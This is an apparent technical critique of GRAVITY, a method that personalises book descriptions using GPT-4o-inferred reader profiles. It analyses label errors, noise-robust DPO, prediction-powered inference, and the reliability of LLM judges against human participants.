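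Li, Sun and Deng quantify this kind of help. If an outside signal $S$ influences the training, the limit on what the model can learn about $X$ from data $D$ rises by $I(X;S\mid D)$, the information that $S$ contains about $X$ beyond the data. They count a fixed teacher model as an outside signal. GPT-4o can contribute a great deal if $X$ is how readers differ in general, but if $X$ is Helena's own values, it contributes nothing beyond her traces, unless its training data happened to include something else she wrote.

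Suppose that GPT-4o can barely distinguish a hundred reviewers by their reviews, and that eighty of them believe in free choice. "Support" is then the best guess for each reviewer, but it is wrong for twenty of them. Better knowledge of such reviewers might correct the estimate of how many believe in free choice from eighty to seventy-eight, but it wouldn't show which ones disagree. Writing thirty scenes per statement instead of three wouldn't show that either.

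The thousand pairs derived from Helena's profile add no information about her beyond what the profile already contains, but her own answers could. Singh and colleagues count each of a user's choices as one bit, so the eight choices they ask for can provide at most eight bits about her, and fewer if her answers are careless or easy to predict.

### When labels flip at random

Labels can be wrong in different ways, and the simplest to analyse is a random flip. Suppose a person prefers text A to text B with probability $p$, and each label has a chance $e$ of ending up reversed. A then appears as the winner with probability

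$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

With $e = 0.16$, a preference of 0.90 looks like $0.16 + 0.68 \times 0.90 = 0.77$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's lead in reward shrinks from 2.2 points to 1.2. A stays ahead for any $e$ below one half.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, start from this model and show how to undo the damage. If $\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l)$ is the ordinary DPO loss for a pair as labelled and $\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)$ is the loss with the label reversed, the corrected loss is

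$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l) - e\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2e}$$

Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels. However, training requires roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs to reach the same accuracy, where $e$ is the probability that a label is flipped. That is about 2.2 times as many at $e = 0.16$ and 25 times as many at $e = 0.4$.

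Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction on a small model that completes film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as a proxy for the true preference. With 40% of the labels flipped, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 on average after 1,000 training steps, compared with 0.99 on clean labels. The corrected loss scored 0.99 despite the flipped labels. A more cautious variant that practitioners had been using, which mixes the two losses without subtracting, scored 0.83, worse than no correction.

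The task was easy and the label flips were perfectly random, so this is close to a best case. *CompassDPO* (2026) describes similar tests on safety data, in which every method, including the corrected loss, performed worse with up to 30% of labels flipped.

### When a verdict is wrong

Each verdict in GRAVITY labels three value pairs, so a wrong verdict flips all three labels together. With 24 wrong verdicts out of 150 and no neutral ones, 72 of her 450 value pairs are wrong, which is again 16%. Random flips at that rate would have weakened a preference of 0.90 to 0.77, but a wrong verdict labels it as a preference for the opposite.

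More data makes the difference larger. The table gives the expected number of statements, out of 150, for which most labels are wrong, calculated from the 16% rate rather than measured.

| Pairs of scenes per statement | Labels flip at random | Verdicts are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 |
| 3 | 10 | 24 |
| 15 | fewer than 1 | 24 |

Li, Sun and Deng make the same point about training in general, and give an example of how much random noise it can tolerate. They had a model judge 1,000 responses against lists of requirements, sixteen times each. It reached the same verdict on every requirement every time for only 24% of the responses. A model trained with this judge still learned to follow instructions well.

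*ABC-Align* (2026) simulates learning from a biased teacher. Each text is represented by 20 random numbers, and a hidden direction $w^*$ in that 20-dimensional space determines which of two texts is better. The teacher labels the pairs using the direction $w^* + \mu v$ instead, where $v$ is a random direction of length one and $\mu$ controls the size of the bias. The share of pairs it gets wrong is the angle between the two directions divided by 180°. In a typical draw, a $\mu$ of about 2.5 puts the teacher's direction 29° away from $w^*$, so 16% of its labels are wrong. A student trained on these labels also ends up 29° away, and more pairs only make it more confident in that direction. If the 16% came from random flips, more pairs would bring the student closer to $w^*$.

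A slight bias can matter if it recurs. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers a bias that moves a preference from 50% to 53%. This shift is negligible in one pair, but across a whole class of prompts it gives one kind of answer a steady advantage in reward. Further training can then make the bias more visible in what the model writes.

Systematic errors aren't always more harmful than random ones, though. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) compared reward models trained on ratings with a consistent shift and on ratings with random errors. The shift made almost no difference, while random errors lowered accuracy, which fell to about chance once all labels were random. A rater who scores everything too generously can still put the texts in the right order, but a wrong judgement about Helena puts them in the wrong order every time.

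Most published corrections wouldn't help Helena. The corrected DPO loss requires a known flip rate and assumes that errors are random. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the rate by testing on held-out data, but held-out pairs from the same profile would contain the same mistakes. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) allows for errors that favour one label, as when an annotator picks the first answer too often. It proves that, because the order of the two texts is arbitrary, such errors have the same effect as random flips at an averaged rate. But a mistake about Helena's values depends on what the scenes are about, regardless of their order. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) acknowledges that real errors vary with the prompt and the texts, and calls learning from such data an open challenge.

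### Learning a person or learning to follow her profile

Even with 400 readers in the training data, GRAVITY's training gives the model little chance to detect a label that doesn't fit a reader, because the paragraph about values in each prompt comes from the same verdicts as the labels. The model gets a pair right by matching the scenes to the paragraph, so the loss is low whether or not the paragraph is true.

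Suppose someone replaced every verdict with a coin toss and rewrote the paragraphs and labels to match. The model could learn the pairs whose values appear in the paragraph just as easily as before. Testing on held-out pairs wouldn't detect that the verdicts were random, because the labels there would follow the same coin tosses. High accuracy on them would show only that the model had learned to follow profiles. This is a deduction from how Dey and colleagues build their prompts, not an experimental result.

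The paragraph leaves out many verdicts, which the model can predict only from the rest of the profile. Mistakes in these verdicts can partly cancel out. If GPT-4o misjudges some Brazilians in one direction and some in the other, the model learns a weaker version of what Brazilians in the sample tend to think. But if GPT-4o attributes traditional views about women to most older men from India, whatever their reviews contain, the model learns to do the same. The model therefore learns the consistent errors, which are likely to include stereotypes.

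Li, Sun and Deng describe a model that learned the wrong thing for a similar reason. They were training a judge to recognise correct solutions in mathematics, code and logic. By accident, all the correct examples came from a family of models that writes at length, and all the incorrect ones came from a terser family, so the judge learned to recognise length and style instead. Its training score kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced test set stalled, and its written reasoning still looked careful. The researchers could catch this because they had solutions known to be right or wrong, and the equivalent check for GRAVITY is to ask the readers.

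A good reply to all this is that following a profile is a useful skill in itself. If Helena could see and correct her profile, a model that follows profiles would follow the corrected one. The wrong verdicts in the training data would then matter much less, since the pairs would still have taught the model how to use a description of a person to choose between texts. Even the coin-toss version would teach that, and it might do so better, because country and gender would no longer help to predict the labels and the model would have to use the stated values.

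FSPO relies on this division of labour. Singh and colleagues train the model on invented people, whose preferences they partly set at random, and then give it real users' own choices. In the terms of Li, Sun and Deng, these choices are the outside signal about the user. The model receives them when it is in use, so they don't have to be in the training data. In a test with 50 participants, people preferred the trained model's answers to the untuned model's 68% of the time.

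GRAVITY could work this way too, but it doesn't for its 400 Amazon reviewers. The final prompt uses the same inferred profile that produced the labels, and no reviewer has seen it. Even if Helena could remove a false sentence about leisure, what the model has learned about middle-aged women from Brazil might still influence the text wherever her profile lacks information. She may also be unable to describe everything she likes, which is why Li and colleagues let their model learn from a user's feedback as well as from a written description of the user.

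### Correcting an average with a small human sample

If a developer can afford to ask some people but not everyone, statistics offers a way to combine their answers with synthetic ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a small set of real answers to measure how far a model's predictions are off, and subtract that error from the predictions for everyone else. In a slightly more general form, the estimate of an average is

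$$\hat\theta = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(Y_j - \lambda f(X_j)\big)$$

- $N$ is the number of people with only a synthetic answer, and $f(\tilde X_i)$ is that answer.
- $n$ is the number of people who were asked; $Y_j$ is the real answer of person $j$ and $f(X_j)$ the synthetic one.
- $\lambda$ is the weight on the synthetic answers. The original method uses 1, and a weight of 0 ignores them.

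*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the predictions are biased.

Suppose a publisher wants to know what share of readers would choose the description of the lighthouse novel that focuses on the period over the one that focuses on the romance. It has synthetic labels for 10,000 readers, and 70% of them are for the period description. It then asks 200 other readers, chosen at random from the same population. The synthetic label is for the period description in 142 cases (71%), but only 116 of these 200 readers (58%) actually choose it. The synthetic labels therefore overestimate the share by 13 percentage points, and with $\lambda = 1$ the corrected estimate is $70 - 13 = 57\%$.

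The margin of error depends on how often labels and answers disagree. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the 95% interval as

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the difference between synthetic and real answers and $\sigma^2_f$ is the variance of the synthetic answers. Say that 29 of the 200 labels wrongly favour the period and 3 wrongly favour the romance, so that 16% are wrong. The interval is then 57% ± 5.3 points. The 200 human answers alone give 58% ± 6.8, and the uncorrected labels give 70% ± 0.9, which is very precise and wrong.

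| Estimate | Share choosing the period | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic labels only | 70% | ± 0.9 |
| Human answers only | 58% | ± 6.8 |
| Synthetic labels, corrected | 57% | ± 5.3 |

With poorer predictions, the correction can widen the margin of error. If 80 of the 200 labels were wrong (53 one way and 27 the other), the average error would still be 13 points, but the margin would grow to ± 8.6, wider than with the human answers alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by choosing $\lambda$ from the data. Here the best $\lambda$ would be about 0.16, and the margin would be almost the same as with the human answers alone.

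Simulated survey respondents seem to be closer to the poor case. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) had language models answer questions about diet, living standards and the US Supreme Court on behalf of real survey participants. The estimated averages were off by 35% to 86%, depending on how the researchers produced the answers. Correcting the estimates with 100 human answers and a tuned weight $\lambda$ reduced the error to between 3% and 5%, but most of that improvement came from the human answers. At best, the synthetic answers were worth another 14 human ones, and with $\lambda$ fixed at 1 they made the estimates less precise than estimates from the human answers alone.

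The guarantee also requires that the people asked come from the same population as the rest, and that the predictions not depend on their answers. Answers from volunteers would therefore need further adjustment, and a developer can't use the same 200 answers both to train the model and to correct it. Krsteski and colleagues found that with a fixed number of human answers, it was better to use most of them for the correction.

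None of this repairs an individual label. About 1,600 of the 10,000 labels in the publisher's data are wrong, and the correction doesn't show which. Subtracting 13 points from Helena's label would turn a 1 into 0.87, which is no better evidence of her preference. Krsteski and colleagues likewise caution that, for surveys, the method guarantees the corrected estimates but not the generated responses.

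*ABC-Align* applies the idea to preference training. A training loss is also an average, so human labels can correct it in the same way. A model trained on a well-corrected loss should learn what people with a profile like Helena's prefer on average, but it would still give two readers with the same profile the same description.

The publisher could also sample Helena's own choices by asking her about a random 20 of her 450 value pairs. If the errors followed the same pattern as before, it could estimate, to within about 17 percentage points, how often she chooses the scene that illustrates a statement. It still wouldn't know which labels were wrong among the 430 pairs she hadn't answered.

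## Experiments scored by a language model

To score the book descriptions generated for GRAVITY's 400 Amazon readers, Dey and colleagues had GPT-4o play each reader. The real readers never saw the descriptions. GPT-4o gets the reader's age, gender and country, plus a summary of the reader that it wrote from all their reviews. In that role, it ranks descriptions of one book by how engaging and interesting they are. The book is a highly rated title in one of the reader's favourite genres that they haven't reviewed. Each method generated 2,000 descriptions, five per reader.

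The rankings give two scores. The top-1 win rate is how often a method's text comes first among all nine, so an average method would score about 11%. The preference gain is how often a method's text ranks above the publisher's original. Despite its name, it is a share, so 50% would mean no overall preference. GPT-4o also separately rates how interesting each text is, from 1 to 5.

### The competing methods

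GRAVITY had seven rivals, all using a small Llama model to write the final text. Five of them only change the prompt:

- BaseRewrite requests a more engaging description and includes nothing about the reader.
- DemoBased adds her age, gender and country.
- UserSummary adds a summary of her reviews, written by GPT-4o.
- LaMP, named after a personalisation benchmark, adds her own reviews of the five books most similar to the one in question.
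- TriAgent writes a first version, gets a list of suggested edits based on the reader's summary, and then rewrites the text.

The other two change the model's weights. UserSFT trains the model to reproduce readers' reviews, given a book's description and the reader's demographics. PrefAlign, the demographic version of DPO, trains it on pairs of descriptions, one lively and one deliberately dull.

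| Method | Top-1 win rate (%) | Preference gain (%) | Interestingness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original description | 0.75 | – | 3.74 |
| BaseRewrite | 1.25 | 63.5 | 3.81 |
| DemoBased | 3.25 | 68.5 | 3.69 |
| UserSummary | 9.25 | 72.0 | 3.98 |
| TriAgent | 7.0 | 73.25 | 3.95 |
| LaMP | 10.0 | 75.5 | 4.06 |
| UserSFT | 19.5 | 74.25 | 3.91 |
| PrefAlign | 22.25 | 79.0 | 4.02 |
| GRAVITY | 26.75 | 82.5 | 4.03 |

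Much of the improvement over the original text requires little or no knowledge of the reader. Simply asking for livelier text produces a version that beats the original 63.5% of the time. PrefAlign, which uses three demographic facts, wins 79.0% of the time, and GRAVITY, which uses a much more detailed profile, scores 3.5 points higher.

The two ranking scores sometimes order the methods differently. LaMP beats the original slightly more often than UserSFT does, but UserSFT ranks first almost twice as often. On interestingness, the top three methods are nearly tied, with LaMP slightly ahead of GRAVITY. These ratings also look unstable. PrefAlign's rating is 4.02 in one table and 4.24 in another for the same task, although its preference gain is the same in both.

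Dey and colleagues also measured how close each text stays to the original, using the same kind of vectors that GRAVITY uses to compare genres. GRAVITY scores 73 out of 100 and PrefAlign 79. They conclude that more than 70% of the content remains consistent, but the score measures similarity of topic and wording, not the share of content kept. In the invented lighthouse example, the villagers who expect Clara to marry would probably lower the score very little.

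### How certain is a lead of 3.5 points?

The abstract that Dey and colleagues published gives GRAVITY's advantage as over 4%. This matches the relative increase, since 3.5 is 4.4% of 79.0. If the comparisons are independent, the 95% margin of error for the gap between two shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons for each method. With $p_1=0.825$, $p_2=0.79$ and $n=2{,}000$, the margin is 2.4 points, so the lead is somewhere between about 1 and 6 points. But the five descriptions for one reader share a persona, and GPT-4o may react to all of them in much the same way. In the extreme case, five rankings contain no more information than one. Then $n=400$, the margin is 5.5 points, and the interval runs from −2 to 9.

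| | Lead over PrefAlign | Margin, 2,000 independent outputs | Margin, 400 independent readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference gain | 3.5 | ± 2.4 | ± 5.5 |
| Top-1 win rate | 4.5 | ± 3.1 | ± 6.8 |

The margins for the win rate account for the fact that only one text can come first. The true margins probably lie between the two columns, though the main results suggest the right-hand one. Every percentage in those results is a multiple of 0.25, the step size for 400 comparisons. With 2,000 comparisons, the step size would be 0.05, and some percentages would probably fall between multiples of 0.25.

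Both methods wrote for the same readers, and a reader who is easy to please raises both scores, so the difference between the methods is more precise than the formula suggests. This helps GRAVITY's case, but with 400 comparisons, the two methods' outcomes would need a correlation of at least about 0.6 for the interval for the preference gain to exclude zero. These margins also don't account for how much the scores might change with another training run.

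### Countries and genres

The overall lead comes almost entirely from two countries.

| Country | GRAVITY, preference gain (%) | PrefAlign (%) | LaMP (%) | Average reviews per reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80.75 | 79.5 | 79.75 | 79 |
| Brazil | 78.5 | 81.25 | 78.75 | 61 |
| India | 83.75 | 74.25 | 70.25 | 56 |
| Japan | 86.25 | 74.5 | 70.5 | 53 |

In Brazil, the demographic baseline beats GRAVITY by 2.75 points and LaMP ties with GRAVITY, though GRAVITY still ranks first most often, at 27.25% to PrefAlign's 24.5%. The margins of error are wide because each country has only 100 readers. Even if all 500 outputs per country were independent, the margins would be about 5 points, larger than the gaps in Brazil and the United States but smaller than those in India and Japan.

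Dey and colleagues suggest that preference data based on cultural values helps most outside the West. That may be right, but the lead is also largest where readers wrote the fewest reviews. With fewer reviews, GPT-4o may rely more on the reader's country, both when it infers her values and when it role-plays her as the judge. Using the same assumptions about what Japanese people like in both steps would then produce a high score in Japan. Four countries are too few to decide between these explanations.

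The country scores also don't quite match the overall ones. Each country has 100 readers, so the four scores should average to the overall score, but they average 82.3% for GRAVITY and 77.4% for PrefAlign. PrefAlign's average differs from its overall score by 1.6 points, almost half of GRAVITY's overall lead.

By genre, GRAVITY beats the original more than 75% of the time for fiction and about 65% for non-fiction. A textbook description presumably leaves less room for story elements such as Clara's struggle with the village. The score is highest in Japan, which is a little surprising because readers' main genres there include engineering and biography.

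### Removing parts of the data

To find out which pairs matter, Dey and colleagues trained GRAVITY with one group of pairs removed at a time. The preference gain fell by 10.3 points without the interest pairs, 8.9 without the value pairs and 8.5 without the personality pairs. Among the personality traits, extraversion (6.0) and openness (5.5) mattered most, while agreeableness and neuroticism made no statistically significant difference.

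These reductions are measured from 86.73%, GRAVITY's score with human participants. Its score with GPT-4o was 82.5%, yet the text names GPT-4o as the judge in this experiment. If GPT-4o scored the reduced models for the 400 readers, 4.2 points of every reduction come from the change of judge. The loss from removing interests would then be 6.1 points instead of 10.3, and GRAVITY would do slightly better without the pairs for agreeableness or neuroticism. GPT-4o may instead have scored descriptions for the study participants, with a result that happened to match the human score to two decimal places.

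Removing a group of pairs also shrinks the training set. The interest pairs are the smallest group, so the amount of data alone can't explain their large effect. But removing the value pairs takes away up to 450 examples per reader, and the score might have fallen by a similar amount if any other 450 had been removed. Giving each reader someone else's value labels would keep the amount of data constant. If the score hardly fell, the labels would have taught the model little about how readers differ.

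Another experiment used the same data for SFT instead of DPO. The model learned to complete sentences about what a reader with given demographics would most likely do in each scene. The SFT model scored 72.6%, against 82.7% for DPO. This gap exceeds the margin of error even with $n=400$, so it is better supported than the lead over PrefAlign. Part of the gap may come from the SFT task, since predicting what a reader would do in a scene is poor training for writing about books.

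### The missing control

GRAVITY and PrefAlign differ in both their training pairs and the prompt for the final description. GRAVITY's prompt includes the paragraph about the reader's values and her personality traits, while PrefAlign's has only her age, gender and country. No baseline gives GRAVITY's full profile to the untuned model.

| Final prompt | Untuned model | Model tuned with DPO |
|---|---|---|
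| Age, gender and country | 68.5% (DemoBased) | 79.0% (PrefAlign) |
| The same, plus values and traits | not tested | 82.5% (GRAVITY) |

The top row is a fair test of tuning because both methods use the same final prompt. Training on lively and dull descriptions added 10.5 points. The bottom row has no such comparison, so we cannot separate the effect of GRAVITY's pairs from the effect of its richer prompt.

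UserSummary gives a rough idea of how much a richer prompt helps by itself. It scored 72.0%, 3.5 points more than DemoBased, and GRAVITY's lead over PrefAlign is also 3.5 points. The extra text in GRAVITY's prompt could therefore account for its whole lead, although the summary differs from GRAVITY's profile and a richer prompt might not help PrefAlign by the same amount.

If instead values and traits in the prompt helped the untuned model no more than a summary of the reader's reviews, the missing figure would be near 72%. GRAVITY's training would then have added about 10 points, roughly as much as PrefAlign's. That would be good evidence for tuning on pairs in general, but not for basing those pairs on values and personality. Measuring the missing figure would require no training, only the untuned model and a prompt that already exists.

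### GPT-4o on both sides

GPT-4o inferred the readers' values, wrote the scenes that illustrate them and judged the results. The persona it plays as a judge comes from the same reviews, though it doesn't include the values GPT-4o inferred earlier. If GPT-4o took Helena's remark about the bakery as a sign that she values freedom, it may well do so again when it summarises her. A description that celebrates Clara's independence would then score well even if Helena doesn't value freedom.

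The texts can make the match with the persona obvious. In one published example, the profile of a young Indian woman lists friendship and excitement among her values, and GRAVITY's description of a teenage romance ends by recommending the book to young readers who love "excitement, connection". An LLM judge that has just been told it is this young woman may reward the wording, while a real young woman may find it crude. The description is also the longest of the four printed for her, and LLM judges are known to favour longer texts. Dey and colleagues mention a limit of six to eight sentences for the prompting methods only.

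A judge may also favour a familiar style. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each write answers to 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a smaller model on each set of answers, then used the original three models to judge the copies. Their leakage score measures how much better a copy does when the judge is its teacher, the model whose answers it was trained on. If the teacher gives its copy a 60% win rate and another judge gives it 40%, the teacher's figure is 20% above the average of the two rates. The score is the mean of this excess for the two copies being compared.

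For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 24% with one small model and 28% with another. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, it was close to zero. That could mean those two judges score answers similarly, in which case a Llama judge wouldn't be a very independent check on GPT-4o. The bias was strongest in the smallest models and on subjective questions, and GRAVITY uses a small model for a subjective task.

The main experiment used SFT, where the model copies everything about the teacher's text, including its style. With DPO, GPT-4o's style should matter less in GRAVITY's value pairs, because GPT-4o wrote both scenes. GPT-4o also wrote both texts in PrefAlign's pairs, so style leakage doesn't clearly favour either method. Shared mistakes about the reader seem the more serious problem.

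### FSPO's results with invented users

FSPO's automatic test includes the prompt comparison that GRAVITY lacks. An LLM judge gets the persona of an invented user and compares a method's answer with that of the untuned Llama model. Singh and colleagues report these win rates for Roleplay, their dataset of everyday advice, with users and questions that the model hadn't trained on:

| Method | What it knows about the user | Win rate (%) |
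|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | nothing | 50.0 |
| Few-shot prompting, untuned | her choices in a few pairs | 63.2 |
| Few-shot SFT | the same choices | 62.8 |
| FSPO | the same choices | 82.6 |
| FSPO with a generated description | the same choices and a description inferred from them | 90.3 |
| Untuned model with the true persona | the full persona | 90.9 |

Prompting and FSPO use the same information, so the 19-point difference comes from training. Training added less when the task was to explain something at one of five levels of education. Prompting with a user's choices reached 92.4% on that task, and FSPO reached 97.8%.

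The last row of the table shows that the untuned model does as well as the best version of FSPO when the true persona is in the prompt. Tuning therefore helped when the model had to work out a user's tastes from a few choices, but it was unnecessary when the model had a complete and correct description. GRAVITY also starts from a written profile, but that profile may be incorrect.

Not all of FSPO's advantage comes from personalisation, either. A model tuned with IPO, a close relative of DPO, scored 72.4%. If this model had no information about individual users, as its name in the results table suggests, about two thirds of FSPO's increase from 50% to 82.6% came from answers that most personas liked better.

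Singh and colleagues leave out pairs on which the judge's choice depends on the order of the answers, as they do in the training data. This makes win rates more extreme. Suppose a method wins 66 comparisons out of 100 and loses 14, and the judge's choice changes with the order on the other 20. Counting each of those 20 as half a win gives a win rate of 76%, while dropping them gives 82.5%. GRAVITY may not have varied the order at all. Its printed prompt puts the original description first, and if the order never varied, any bias in the judge for or against the first text would have distorted every preference gain.

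### Can a judge predict one person's choice?

Researchers can check the judge's prediction about a real person against that person's own answer, which they can't do with an invented one. Dong, Hu and Collier (*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, 2024) gave models a description of a real person and two possible answers, and asked which one the person had preferred or given. Random guessing would be right half the time.

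| Data | GPT-4's agreement with the person (%) |
|---|---|
| Reddit posts that reveal a personal attribute | 94.6 |
| PRISM, choices between model replies | 72.8 |
| OpinionQA, answers to American opinion surveys | 63.5 |
| Reactions to distressing news articles | 59.1 |

The Reddit task is the easiest because one text plainly matches the persona. If the persona mentions enjoying the outdoors, for example, a text about hiking is the obvious choice. GRAVITY's judge may have a similarly easy task when a description repeats the reader's profile.

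Accuracy was much higher on PRISM than on the surveys, but the personas contributed almost nothing to that result. According to Dong and colleagues' counts, GPT-4 was still right 72.7% of the time when it was given only a participant's religion. They explain that one of the two replies was often simply better, so most people would have chosen it. On the surveys, where neither answer is better in that sense, accuracy fell from 63% to 59% when GPT-4 was given only religion. Much more information about the person therefore added only four or five points.

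Dong and colleagues had GPT-4 rate its certainty from 1 to 100, and the ratings partly reflected its accuracy. On the survey questions, it was right in 80% of the cases it rated at least 80, but those were only 16% of the total. On PRISM, it was right in 91% of such cases, which made up 12% of the total. GPT-3.5's stated certainty was no guide to its accuracy. A test of book descriptions could count only the rankings to which the judge assigns high certainty, but the remaining readers would probably be those who fit expectations best.

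People also find the task hard. Three crowdworkers per question tried to predict 300 of the survey answers from the same descriptions, and their majority vote was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. The task seems hard mainly because a short description doesn't determine what someone thinks.

In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine computer science students read users' profiles and compared pairs of answers for those users. The LLM judge agreed with the students' majority in 90% of cases. This is good evidence that the judge and the students interpret a profile in the same way, but none of the students was the user, so it doesn't show that the user would agree with them. GPT-4 and the crowdworkers might also have agreed with each other often, but both were wrong about the actual person more than a third of the time.

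LLM judges don't always agree with each other, either. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) reports that LLM judges comparing answers for the same persona agreed 78% of the time, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.39 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). An evaluation with a single judge, such as GRAVITY's with GPT-4o, can't detect this disagreement.

### Harder tests with real choices

Some pairs are easy to judge without knowing who is asking, so a stricter test leaves them out. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) built such a test in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, using choices that real people made in PRISM and on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models. They kept only users with at least five pairs, questions that seemed open to personal taste, and pairs on which five LLM judges strongly disagreed.

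Without any information about the participant, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model correctly predicted 54.4% of the PRISM choices. Its accuracy was 53.9% with the participant's demographics and 53.8% with a persona that a model had written from her earlier choices. Only a selection of those choices helped, raising accuracy to 57.8%. The pattern on Chatbot Arena was similar, with 56.7% for no information, 53.7% for a persona and 62.0% for earlier choices, though with a margin of error of about four points.

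These scores are low partly by design, since Ryan and colleagues selected pairs that judges find hard. Even so, the comparison between kinds of information is unfavourable to profile-based methods, because turning a person's choices into a description seems to have lost what was useful in them. Personas helped slightly more with a model of eight billion weights, raising its accuracy on PRISM from 52.8% to between 53.7% and 55.0%, depending on the instructions for writing the persona.

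Test questions that give away their own answers can be detected without real users. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave models long conversations with invented users and then asked multiple-choice questions about the users' preferences. The models scored far above chance, but much closer to chance when they had to assess one option at a time. If a user dislikes something, all three wrong options contain it, so a model can find the right answer by picking the odd one out. The obvious control is to remove the user's information and measure how much the score falls.

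### When individual errors matter

A judge can be wrong about many individuals and still rank the methods correctly. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to test the two abilities separately. It first compares a model's ratings with people's own ratings of the same items, then checks whether both sets of ratings produce the same ranking of competing recommendation systems. Applying this to GRAVITY would require readers to judge at least some of the descriptions themselves.

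If GPT-4o's errors were random, they would shrink the differences between methods, and GRAVITY's true advantage would be larger than the measured one. For example, if a tenth of the verdicts were reversed, a true lead of 4.4 points would be measured as 3.5. But a judge that errs at random in 27% of cases, roughly GPT-4's rate on PRISM, could never report a preference gain above 73%, even if every reader preferred the new text. GRAVITY's gain is 82.5%, so either GPT-4o errs less often on book descriptions or its errors tend to favour the rewritten texts. The first explanation is plausible, since a bland original is easy to beat. If the second is true, the errors might also favour some methods over others, which would make the ranking of methods less certain.

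How much personalisation can achieve depends on how much people differ. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight ways of predicting individual preferences on three datasets. In one dataset, simulated users have opposite tastes by design, and the best and worst methods differed in performance by up to 36%. Another contains real judgements of summaries by five people, and all five agreed on about half the pairs. On that dataset, nearly all methods performed about the same, including an ordinary model that makes the same predictions for every user.

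Simulated users also never contradict themselves, whereas Dong and colleagues estimate that people's consistency on such tasks is probably at most 0.9, where 1 is perfect. Results from simulated users can therefore exaggerate how well a method would work with people. The weakest approach in Dong and colleagues' comparison put a user's most relevant past choices into the prompt of a seven-billion-parameter model, which then did little better than chance. GRAVITY's prompting baselines also use a small model and might have performed better with a larger one.

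Dong and colleagues found two further effects that an average preference score doesn't reveal. First, after training on the simulated users' preferences, models that score answers lost up to 20% on tests of safety and reasoning, while training on the summaries had almost no such effect. The second effect appeared in the third dataset, a version of *PersonalLLM* with eight simulated users, one of whom sides with the majority only a third of the time. The ordinary model failed to predict this user's choices, and the method with the best average predicted them only partly, although a model trained on this user's data alone succeeded. GRAVITY's published scores are averages over readers, countries or genres, so they would not reveal a reader whose tastes GPT-4o consistently gets wrong.

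## Experiments with human participants

Dey and colleagues tested GRAVITY's book descriptions on 120 people, recruiting 30 each from the United States, Brazil, India and Japan through Prolific. They tuned a model on pairs built from the participants' profiles, so GRAVITY's descriptions were written for the people judging them rather than for personas. Each participant read three descriptions of each of ten popular books in genres they liked: the publisher's original, one from TriAgent (the prompting method that drafts, suggests edits and rewrites) and one from GRAVITY. Participants ranked the three by how engaging and interesting they found them, and rated each from 1 to 5.

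| Description | Ranked first (%) | Ranked above the original (%) | Interestingness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.8 | – | 3.48 |
| TriAgent | 30.9 | 78.9 | 4.09 |
| GRAVITY | 61.3 | 86.7 | 4.15 |

According to the paper's abstract, people preferred GRAVITY's texts more than 86% of the time, but that figure refers only to the comparison with the original. People also preferred TriAgent's texts to the original 78.9% of the time, even though TriAgent had no preference training for these readers.

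Dey and colleagues don't report how often GRAVITY's text ranked above TriAgent's, but the table implies that it did between 61% and 69% of the time. GRAVITY's text came first in 61.3% of rankings and TriAgent's in 30.9%. The original came first in the other 7.8%, and for those the table doesn't show which of the two methods ranked higher.

GRAVITY's lead in first places is unlikely to be chance. The paper gives no margins of error for the rankings, but the lead is 30 points, with a margin of error of 16 even if each participant's ten rankings count as only one. The improvement may still be slight, because the two methods' interestingness ratings differ by only 0.06, and rankings will show a large lead if most readers find one text even a little better than another.

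The human results also somewhat support using GPT-4o as a judge. GRAVITY's preference gain was 9 points higher than TriAgent's in the automatic test with Amazon readers, and 8 points higher among human participants. The readers, books and profiles differed, so this is only a rough check, but GPT-4o doesn't seem to have greatly exaggerated the gap between these two methods.

However, the participants didn't see output from GRAVITY's strongest rivals. In the automatic test, TriAgent did worse than PrefAlign, UserSFT and LaMP on both ranking scores. The study therefore doesn't show whether GRAVITY's small lead over PrefAlign is real. The paper is also inconsistent about which rival the participants saw, since the study design and the results table name TriAgent, while the table's caption and the discussion name LaMP.

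The differences between the texts may sometimes have been obvious. A sample screen shows three descriptions of a novel about two girls whose friendship has ended. One is emotional, one reads like a publisher's blurb, and one says flatly that the book shows how friendships can change. The screen doesn't show which method produced each description, but the flat one is probably a rewrite. A reader could rank it last whatever their values.

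### Profiles from a questionnaire

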